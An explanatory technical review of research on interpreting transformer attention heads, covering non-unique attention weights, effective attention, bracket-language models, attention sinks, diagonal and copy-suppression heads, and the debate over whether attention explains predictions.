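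The non-negativity requirement rarely rules out alternatives completely. A softmax gives every visible token a weight above 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. But the number of directions doesn't indicate how far the weights can move, and Brunner and colleagues note that they can move very little when nearly all the attention is on one token. With the same values of 1, 2 and 3, take the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which output 1.03. The only other weights with that output lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). The first token's weight is almost fixed because its value is the lowest, so no mixture of the other two can match it. The second token's weight can fall almost to 0, because an equal mixture of the first and third tokens also gives 2.

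So the theorem is most damaging for diffuse attention over a long text and least damaging for a very sharp head that reads a distinctive value, which is what people usually mean by a retrieval head.

Two different sets of attention weights can give the same output on one input and different outputs on another. With values 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) both output 2. If the third value changes to 5, the first set still outputs 2, but the second outputs 3. The two patterns are therefore different computations, and one well-chosen change to the input can distinguish them. Researchers can also record the weights directly, so there is no doubt about which ones the head used.

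### Attempts to make the weights unique

Brunner and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call effective attention. To find it, they remove from each row of weights the component whose products with the values sum to zero. The remainder is at right angles to that component and has the smallest sum of squares of any set of numbers that gives the same output. For values of 1, 2 and 3 and an output of 2, it is (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), whichever row of the table the head used. These numbers sum to 6/7 instead of 1, and with other values some of them can be negative.

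On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention in BERT were identical below 64 tokens, as the theory requires, and their correlation fell as passages got longer. Earlier research found that heads in BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a segment. That peak disappeared in effective attention, so it had no influence on those heads' outputs. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) checked this on several language-understanding tasks. Effective attention gave negligible weight to the separator and punctuation and highlighted features relevant to the task, but it still gave weight to the classification token, another of BERT's special tokens.

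Effective attention can therefore expose a large weight that has no effect on the output, but it is a poor guide to where a head reads. For fixed values, the output determines effective attention, so it adds no information about the weights beyond what the output already contains. In the three-token example, its largest entry is on the third token even when the head puts all its attention on the second.

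Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, object that weights that don't form a probability distribution are hard to interpret. Their alternative, efficient attention, also requires each row to sum to 1. For all three rows of the table, efficient attention is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so a head that retrieves the middle token looks like one that averages the tokens uniformly.

Naim and Asher also present a proof that efficient attention is never negative, but the claim is false. If five tokens have values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all the attention is on the last, efficient attention is (−0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6). These weights sum to 1 and correctly output 4, but the first is negative. The original weights were already unique, because only full attention on the last token can output 4. Softmax can only approach full attention on one token, but with 0.99 on the last token and the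 rest spread evenly, the first token's efficient attention is still −0.195.

Their argument for wanting unique weights is better than their construction. An explanation such as "the model answered Lima because the head attended to Lima" implies that different attention would have led to a different answer. If many very different patterns give the same answer, that implication is false. They add that non-unique weights are harmless in some tasks. For example, a film review may contain several passages that each show the critic liked the film, and attending to any one of them would be enough to classify the review.

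Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, also object that Brunner and colleagues only require the alternative weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, when a head must be able to produce them from queries and keys. The matrix of scores before the softmax is a product of queries and keys of width d_k, so its rank is at most d_k, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same d_k or fewer rows. Many alternative attention matrices would need scores of higher rank.

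To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They took a sample of reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long and, for each one, generated 1,000 alternative attention matrices that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative required a score matrix of full rank, which for reviews this long is above the head's limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

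This shows that a head has less freedom than the original theorem implies, but it doesn't show that the real weights are unique. Randomly generated matrices almost always have full rank, so the search was unlikely to find a low-rank alternative even if many existed. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore call the weights "more identifiable" and say they can still be non-unique.

The three-token example passes the stricter test even with d_k = 1. If the tokens have keys of 0, 1 and 0, a query of 10 produces scores of 0, 10 and 0 and puts nearly all the attention on the middle token. A query of −10 splits it between the outer tokens, and a query of 0 spreads it evenly across all three. The output is 2 for all three queries.

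A more reliable remedy is to widen the values. Bhardwaj and colleagues increased d_v from 64 to 512 and added the heads' outputs together instead of concatenating them. In a trained model, this made the weights unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of width 64, accuracy on the film reviews was 87.7%, compared with 80.3% for the standard design. But the standard design reached 88.4% with keys of width 1, so the task hardly required precise matching of queries and keys. These accuracies are therefore weak evidence about models that have to find one record among thousands.

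### Flat retrieval and sharp aggregation

A head with perfectly even attention can still pass on a single item. If four tokens have values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 and each gets a weight of 1/4, the output is 2, a quarter of the first value. A later layer can recover the 8 by multiplying by 4. Normalised entropy is 1 and target mass is at chance, but the head has copied one item at a reduced scale. The selection happened in the OV circuit, which wrote zero for the other three tokens.

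The values don't depend on the query, so a head with even attention writes the same thing for every query that sees the same tokens. It could pass on the only city in a text, but it couldn't by itself return Lima for a query about Ben and Rome for a query about Cara. If the vectors have room, it could also write each person's city along a separate direction, and a later feed-forward layer could select the right one.

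Sharp attention can also pass on an aggregate. Suppose an earlier head averages the values 4, 6 and 11 and stores the result, 7, at a full stop. A later head that puts all its attention on the full stop outputs 7. The entropy of its attention weights is 0, but it retrieves a summary of three items. This may happen in language models whose heads read from summary tokens.

### Nested brackets

The examples so far involve one head and a few invented numbers. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies whole models on a task with a known solution. The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" belongs to the language but "([)]" doesn't. The bounded version limits the nesting depth.

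The standard way to process such strings is with a stack. The program adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when its partner arrives. The top of the stack is therefore the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which determines the next closing bracket. After "([][]", only the round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be ")". A head that attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket has a *stack-like* attention pattern. Earlier researchers had observed such patterns in trained models and shown mathematically how a transformer could use them.

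Wen and colleagues' theory covers two-layer transformers. To simplify the analysis, they assume that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer attends over these outputs, rescales the result to a standard length and passes it to a feed-forward network.

Such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if it satisfies the balance condition, provided that the normalisation doesn't remove any bracket's value. A matched pair has no effect on what may come next, so its two contributions must cancel. Suppose the head gives an opening bracket a weight of 0.2 and its partner 0.1. If their writes are +3 and −6 along the same direction, they contribute 0.6 and −0.6. Another query might give the pair weights of 0.04 and 0.02, and the contributions would still cancel. The condition requires the ratio between the two weights to be the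 same for every closing bracket that acts as the query. It doesn't fix how much attention the pair gets in total, or how much goes to the bracket that is still open.

The proof that balance is necessary works by inserting more and more copies of a matched pair into a string. If each copy left even a small remainder, the remainders would add up until they outweighed everything else. After rescaling, the output would depend only on the inserted pairs and not on which bracket was still open. Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version for models that are nearly perfect on strings of a given length, in which the permitted remainder shrinks as the length grows.

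Attention spread evenly over the tokens also satisfies the condition if the two brackets in each pair write equal and opposite values. In the earlier example "([][]", with a start token added in front, each of the six tokens gets a weight of 1/6. The start token writes nothing. The round bracket writes +1 along a direction reserved for round brackets at depth 1, each "[" writes +1 along a direction for square brackets at depth 2, and each "]" writes −1 along the same direction as "[". The square brackets contribute 1/6 − 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. Only the round bracket's contribution is left, and rescaling removes the factor of 1/6. If several brackets are still open, the output contains all of them, and the feed-forward network picks the deepest.

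Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck strings of any length with even attention in both layers and no information about position beyond the causal mask and a start token. The first layer finds the nesting depth by comparing the surplus of opening brackets with the start token's share of the attention. A head could support counting people in a list in much the same way. Models they trained with attention fixed to be even reached over 99% accuracy.

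### What the trained bracket models did

A proof that such solutions exist does not show whether training finds them. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training. Most of their second-layer attention patterns weren't stack-like, and the patterns changed with the random initialisation, the learning rate and the way the model represented type and depth.

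To quantify this, they compared the attention matrices from 40 training runs on one string of 16 brackets. For each pair of runs, they summed the squared differences between matrix entries. The sum averaged 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated attention. They concluded that different initialisations lead to very different heads.

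Those figures are hard to interpret on their own because two rows that put all their attention on different tokens differ by 2. A total of 2.20 could therefore come from complete disagreement in about one row or from mild disagreement in all of them. The appendix has stronger evidence, from a slightly different architecture and 40 strings of 19 brackets. Across eight combinations of bracket types, depth and number of layers, the average difference was at most 0.23 in the first layer, where attention was close to even. It was between 5.1 and 9.3 in the second layer. In models with three layers, it was between 23.6 and 25.7 in the third, which is equivalent to complete disagreement in about 12 or 13 rows. The random baseline was 3.33. Trained models can exceed it because random rows spread their attention widely and so resemble each other, while sharp rows with different peaks don't.

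The runs were similarly accurate on short strings, but their accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets was far from perfect, so they hadn't all learned a rule that works at every length. Some of the variety in attention is therefore variety among imperfect solutions. In models built with the simplified first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on the long strings. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss for predictions that change when matched brackets are added to the front of the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. When they repeated the test on strings that could end with brackets still open, the violations no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

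Regular-looking attention can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model that copied its input with over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets and another to particular bracket types, though neither pattern has anything to do with copying. The residual stream already holds each token at its own position, so the model can copy without moving information between positions. Similarly, if the final output matrix is zero, the model outputs zero for every input, whatever its attention patterns.

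Wen and colleagues extend the theory to larger models by having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. This proves that solutions without stack-like attention exist in larger models too, but not that training on ordinary text often finds them. They acknowledge that interpretable patterns can emerge, and that researchers can work out the circuits of a particular model by studying more than one component at a time. Even among the bracket models, the variation between runs depended heavily on the design. When they built in a first layer that supplied only type and depth, the average difference between runs on the 16-bracket string fell from over 2 to 0.24.

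## Measuring what a head adds from the tokens it attends to

Position j adds a_j W_O v_j to a head's output, so the attention weight a_j can mislead on its own, and researchers can correct for this by measuring the whole product. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) uses the product's length, ‖a_j W_O v_j‖.

### What vector lengths changed about BERT

Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator and classification tokens, commas and full stops. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT's 144 heads on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that these tokens contributed little once they took the length of W_O v_j into account. For the separator, the rank correlation between the attention weight and this length was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter when the weight was larger. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25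 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens. This would explain why changing the weights on the separator had made no difference to BERT's predictions in an earlier experiment.

Rarer words also tended to have longer writes. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its write, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words like "the" by writing less from them, which a plot of attention weights can't show.

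For most tokens, though, the correction is modest. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that within a head, the value vectors of all tokens except the first have nearly the same length. Their lengths typically varied by about 22% around the mean, which is too little to overturn a clear peak in the attention weights. The paper measures v_j before the output matrix, which could stretch some values more than others. If the lengths vary as little after that matrix, multiplying by length mainly corrects the weight of the first token and leaves the ranking of the others largely unchanged.

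### Word alignment in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested vector lengths against human judgements. They trained models to translate German into English, then used attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. This is top-1 retrieval, with human-annotated word pairs as the targets. They scored the guesses by alignment error rate, where lower is better, averaged over five training runs.

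The model takes the previous English word as input while it predicts the next one. When the input is "a" and the next word is "student", early layers attend to "ein" and later layers to "Schüler", so the researcher has to decide whether the German word at the peak counts as a guess for the input word or the output word.

| Peak counts as a guess for | Largest weight, best layer | Largest contribution, best layer |
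|---|---|---|
| The output word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The input word | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Using contribution length lowered the error by about 5 or 6 points, partly because the end-of-sentence token got large attention weights but its vectors were short. Changing the target word, and with it the hypothesis about what the layer was doing, lowered the error by 16 to 18 points, about three times as much. With both changes, attention had a slightly lower error than fast_align, a standard alignment program (28.4), but a higher error than GIZA++, another such program (21.0).

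In the input setting, the layer with the largest average contributions was also the most accurate, so researchers could have found it without the human alignments. In the output setting, choosing the layer this way gave an error of 83.0. Large contributions therefore identified a useful layer only when the researchers were looking for the right relationship.

### Why heads attend to tokens that hold nothing useful

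BERT's separator token is an attention sink. In models with a causal mask, the sink is usually the first token. A softmax gives every visible token some weight, and the weights must sum to 1, so a head's attention weights can't all be zero even when the head adds nothing to the output.

Suppose a head copies city names. It can attend to the first token and to three cities. The first token always scores 4 and adds nothing to the head's output. Each city would add 5 to the logit of its own name if it got all the attention. Where no city is needed, all three cities score 0. The first token then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or 0.95, of the attention, and the head adds only 0.09 to each city's logit. After "Ben lives in", Lima's score rises to 8. Its weight becomes 0.98, the first token's weight falls to 0.02, and the head adds 4.9 to the logit of "Lima".

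The sink therefore works like a volume control. If it writes nothing,

head output = (1 − a_sink) Σ_j b_j W_O v_j

where the sum covers the other tokens and b_j are their weights, rescaled to sum to 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls 1 − a_sink an implicit gate. In the example, it is 0.05 when the head is idle and 0.98 when it retrieves Lima. Dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights discards this factor, so the idle head would appear to average the three cities evenly.

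Entropy is misleading in the opposite direction. The idle head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token and has a normalised entropy of 0.19. A head that put 0.95 on Lima and spread the rest evenly would have the same entropy, even though it retrieves a city and the idle head does nothing.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with all its attention on a sink outputs zero only if the sink's value vector is zero. The paper also reports an experiment with a single head trained on random tokens. A fixed direction in the input determines how strongly the head should respond, so a permanently inactive head can't solve the task. The trained head shrank one token's value vector almost to zero and attended to that token whenever it needed to output nothing.

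The first token is a convenient sink because every later query can attend to it in any text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that a sink forms there within two layers, even without the special marker that normally starts a text. The vector at that position settles into a fixed direction with little meaning. The paper also cites experiments in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier positions was enough to turn it into a sink. The first token likewise can attend only to itself, because of the causal mask.

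If heads use sinks because they need a way to switch off, sinks should disappear when the model has another way to do it. There is good evidence that they do:

- One remedy adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights can sum to less than 1. This has the same effect as an invisible token with a score of 0 that writes nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that it cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.
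- Another multiplies each head's output by a learned gate that depends on the query. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a model of 15 billion parameters with such gates cut the share from 46.7% to 4.8%, with slightly better predictions.

The gates are more informative because they leave the softmax unchanged. The weights still have to sum to 1, but the sinks mostly disappear. The sum constraint therefore leads to sinks only when a head has no other way to add nothing to the residual stream.

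*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this with a proof for a task in which the model should act only after a trigger token. Any single-layer softmax model that comes close to solving the task must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever it should not act. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task without a sink. The paper also describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many different tokens in code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text. A researcher who tested only on Wikipedia might wrongly conclude that this head never does anything.

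A sink's value is often small but not zero. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens in parallel, and whose sinks move around during generation. In one model, the sinks' value vectors had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. In another, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79. At the first model's averages, a sink with 0.9 of the attention would contribute a vector of length 2.1, and the remaining tokens together would contribute at most 0.8. It is therefore too strong to call such a head switched off, since it may be adding much the same vector whatever the text contains.

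### Repairing collapsed heads in BLOOM

Entropy can't separate a sink from a sharp retriever, so *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) uses both entropy and the first token's share of attention to classify heads in BLOOM, a family of language models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 242 of the 384 heads put at most 50% of their attention on the first token, and Schallon called these healthy. Another 136 put between 50% and 95% there, and 3 put more than 95%. The remaining 3 had unusually low entropy for some other reason.

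Schallon gave the collapsed heads new random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero, so they added nothing at first. After further training of only those heads, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy. Training the collapsed heads without resetting them had restored none of them.

But "healthy" here means only that most of a head's attention goes to tokens other than the first. The evidence that the repair helped is mixed. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve new prompts. When Schallon retrained the heads on ordinary web text instead, perplexity on other web text fell from 32.42 to 29.30. The extra training on similar text could explain that drop even if the revived heads do nothing that the old ones couldn't.

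The paper's explanation for the collapse also seems to have it backwards. BLOOM represents position with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, with a different slope for each head. Schallon attributes the collapse to the steepest slopes, but the heads that collapse most in the paper's own list have the shallowest. At a distance of 100 tokens, ALiBi subtracts 71 from the score in the first head of each layer, which has the steepest slope, and 0.39 in the last, which has the shallowest. A head with a penalty of 71 could hardly attend to a distant first token. A more likely explanation is that shallow slopes let a head use the first token as a sink.

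### The diagonal as an off switch

A head can also stop moving information between positions by having each position attend to itself. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* calls a sink a hard switch, because the head writes nothing, and says a diagonal pattern can serve as a soft one. In a diagonal pattern, position i still receives W_O v_i, which depends only on its own vector, so the head processes each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

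The length of a head's contribution identifies an attention sink, but not a diagonal head, where each token attends to itself. A diagonal head may write long vectors at every position and so score high on this measure, even though it moves no information between tokens.

Even if it had no sink, a head could in principle write nothing by mixing values that cancel, or by having a token with a value of zero attend to itself. The paper proves that neither works under certain conditions, roughly because other positions may later have to copy the same tokens, so their values can't be zero or cancel. It finds that these conditions hold in the trained models it examines.

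Even when a soft switch would do, a model can usually learn a sink with smaller weights than a diagonal. To create a sink, the query and key matrices need only one shared direction that makes every token attend most to the first. For a diagonal, each token has to attend to itself more than to any other token, which takes many directions. In the simplest case, where all the token vectors are at right angles, the weight size needed for T tokens after the first is proportional to √(T + 1) for a sink and T + 1 for a diagonal. With T = 99, these values are 10 and 100. If the diagonal's update is useful, it can offset some of this difference, because a model with a sink has to produce the same update in a feed-forward layer.

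Trained models use diagonals, but less often than sinks. The paper finds that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal. The Llama heads are still more than a tenth of that model's non-sink heads, which implies that around 94% of its heads are sinks by the same threshold.

The speech-recognition experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits the idea of a soft switch well. Replacing the top two attention layers, which were highly diagonal, with feed-forward layers barely changed the error rate on read-aloud newspaper text, but removing the two layers without replacement raised it from 3.5% to 4.0%. The top layers were therefore useful, but they didn't have to move information between positions.

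The same held for telephone conversations, where the word error rate was 9.0% for the original model, 8.9% with two layers replaced and 9.5% with three. On a harder set of calls, the rates were 18.1%, 17.6% and 18.5%. The models with replaced layers were new ones trained without attention in those layers, so removing the trained heads from the original might still have raised its error rate.

Layer averages can also hide heads that move information. In layers 6 to 8 of the original model, two of the four heads had a diagonality between 0.93 and 0.99, while the other two were between 0.63 and 0.77. Replacing a whole layer because its average diagonality was high would remove the less diagonal heads too.

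### Heads that attend to the right token and suppress it

A head can attend to the right token, write a long vector from it and still make the right answer less likely. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two such heads among the 144 in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It preferred the correct name, here "Mary", in 99.3% of cases.

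To find the heads that affect the answer directly, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. Three heads, which they called name movers, raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". Two others, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), lowered it.

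The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The two negative heads also attend to it, so by target attention mass, all five would count as retrieving "Mary". The two groups differ in their OV circuits. Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of individual names through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the negative heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so these heads reliably lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

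*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and explained why a model would learn to suppress correct answers. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so head 10.7 suppresses it even though it is the right answer. Across ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions.

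McDougall and colleagues found this rule in the head's weights as well as in its behaviour:

- **Writing:** for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most.
- **Reading:** when the query represents a prediction of a particular token, that token gets the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary.
- **Real text:** where the head's attention to a token was large, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

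McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. They kept only the part of each write that lowers the attended token's own logit, and only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so the rule describes the head's reading more accurately than its writing. They say they can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a token.

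In this case, the attention pattern of head 10.7 largely shows which token the head is about to act on, but not that it will suppress that token.

Larger models have similar heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that lower the repeated name's logit in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it selected the head whose replacement by an average most weakened the preference for the correct name. These heads put 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 of their attention on the second occurrence of the repeated name, and changed its logit by −6.2, −2.1 and −7.3, respectively. The repeated name is the wrong answer, so these heads help the model, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small suppress the correct name. Logits in different models aren't strictly comparable, but the largest reduction came from the head with the second-highest attention weight.

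### What contribution length leaves out

Contribution length can't distinguish a name mover from a negative head, because a write of +5 to the logit of "Mary" and a write of −5 have the same length. It also doesn't show when contributions cancel. In the bracket example, the writes of 0.6 and −0.6 each have a length of 0.6 but sum to zero.

To account for direction, researchers can take the dot product of the head's contribution with a particular token's direction in the unembedding matrix. The result is a signed number that estimates how much the contribution raises or lowers that token's logit. Gema and colleagues base their logit-contribution scoring on this method and use it to find retrieval heads. The estimate is approximate because the model rescales the final vector before it computes the logits. It also depends on choosing the right token. If a head writes "Peru" when the researcher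 is measuring "Lima", the score may be close to zero.

A projection onto the logits also misses heads that affect the prediction through later layers. Wang and colleagues found four heads that attend to the second "John". The heads' output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", the correct answer. These four heads weren't among the few with a large direct effect on the logits, and their target attention mass would be low if the researcher had marked "Mary" as the target.

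Contributions also depend on what other heads have already written. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, head 11.10 has less left to suppress, so it contributes less than it would without 10.7. Backup heads are a more extreme case, since they normally contribute little and start copying names only after researchers remove the name movers. A head's measured contribution in one run can therefore be a poor guide to what it would add if something else in the model changed.

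## Changing the attention weights and watching the output

To see how the answer would change if a head attended elsewhere, researchers can overwrite the attention weights and leave the rest of the model alone. The head's contribution in one run doesn't show this. Overwriting the weights became a prominent method in 2019 and 2020, during a dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions.

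### Attention on top of a recurrent network

Most of the models in that dispute weren't transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state. A bidirectional one does this from both ends, so the vector h_t that it produces at word t can contain information about any other word. One attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

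prediction = σ(θ · Σ_t a_t h_t)

Here θ is a learned vector and σ converts the result into a probability.

Jain and Wallace trained these models on ten datasets, for tasks that included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news articles. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

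They tested how closely attention weights agreed with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the output changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. For long film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the rankings agreed on just over two thirds of pairs. Across all the datasets, averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

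Much of the disagreement between attention and gradients comes from the recurrent network. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, τ between the two measures rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Part of that rise follows from the formula. If h_t depends only on word t, the gradient for that word contains a_t as a factor, so a larger weight tends to mean a larger gradient. In an LSTM, changing one word also changes the vectors at other positions, and the gradient adds up all those effects. A large weight on h_t therefore applies to whatever the network has stored at position t, which may have little to do with word t.

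Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long tail of irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on all but one dataset, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Shuffling, replacing and removing weights

To test whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on the word "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

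They also searched for the most different set of weights that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. For many texts, the difference came close to 0.69. In the film review, the alternative weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original attention was sharply peaked.

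The clearest exception was patients the model classed as diabetic. Only a few words in their notes indicate the disease, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tried a simpler change. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision flipped. As a control, they did the same to a different weight chosen at random. If attention marks importance, many decisions should flip only when the largest weight is removed, and almost none should flip only when the random one is. They call the single-weight results "tentatively positive" for attention. But in many cases neither removal flipped the decision, which surprised them because these models typically attended over ten sentences or fewer.

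An unchanged decision is weak evidence that the item with the highest weight didn't matter. Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with a weight of 1 each would add −4, −3 and +1 to the logit of "positive". The weighted total is −3.2. If the first sentence is removed and the other weights are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, the total is −2.0. The decision is still "negative", even though the first sentence contributed −2.4 of the original −3.2.

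### Why altered weights are not a rival model

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. In a trained model, an attention module computes the weights from the text, and this module is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the module and chosen new weights separately for each text. They therefore hadn't shown that a single model would attend to "was" in this review and some other odd word in the next, and still classify both correctly.

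Choosing weights separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom. Long film reviews average 179 tokens, and the prediction is a single number, so many different sets of weights give the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained adversarial models, each of which learned to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention as far as possible from the original's, with one set of parameters for all texts. They also trained a version of the original with its attention fixed to be uniform, to test whether the task needed attention. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

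A further test used each set of weights in a simple network that processes every word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too.

| F1 score | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Even attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
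| Word-by-word network, even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversaries' attention diverged from the original's by 0.58 to 0.65 on average, close to the maximum. Three of them still predicted about as well as the original model, so models with very different attention can perform similarly. On the diabetes notes, the adversary did worse than a model with uniform attention, although a milder adversary with a divergence of 0.41 matched the original's score of 0.775. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on some tasks, but that choosing weights separately for each text had made it look considerably easier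 than it is.

Some divergence in attention arises without adversarial training. Retraining the original model from eight random starting points hardly changed its attention on short film reviews, but the attention varied widely for patients without diabetes. A large adversarial divergence for those patients is therefore less impressive.

In the word-by-word network, the original model's weights worked better than the weights the network learned, while the adversary's weights did worse than uniform weights on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary training teaches attention something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but the test doesn't show that the adversary's weights misrepresent how the adversary works. The adversary's LSTM may have moved the evidence to other positions, where its attention read it.

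Later evidence fits this explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information the vectors h_t carried about the model's output. Vectors with larger weights tended to carry more, even in models trained adversarially, though small differences in weight did not reliably show which vector carried more. A large weight can therefore mark an informative vector even when the word at that position is uninformative.

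### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the dispute was about what counts as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. For example, a separate text generator trained on human explanations can produce plausible reasons for a model's decisions, but nothing guarantees that the decisions were based on them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences.

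Wiegreffe and Pinter draw the same distinction. They hold that a plausible explanation can still have value when others exist, but that a researcher who wants the one faithful account of a prediction should be wary of attention, since other models can reach the same prediction with different weights. They don't argue that causal intervention is necessary, though Kadem and Zheng credit them with that argument.

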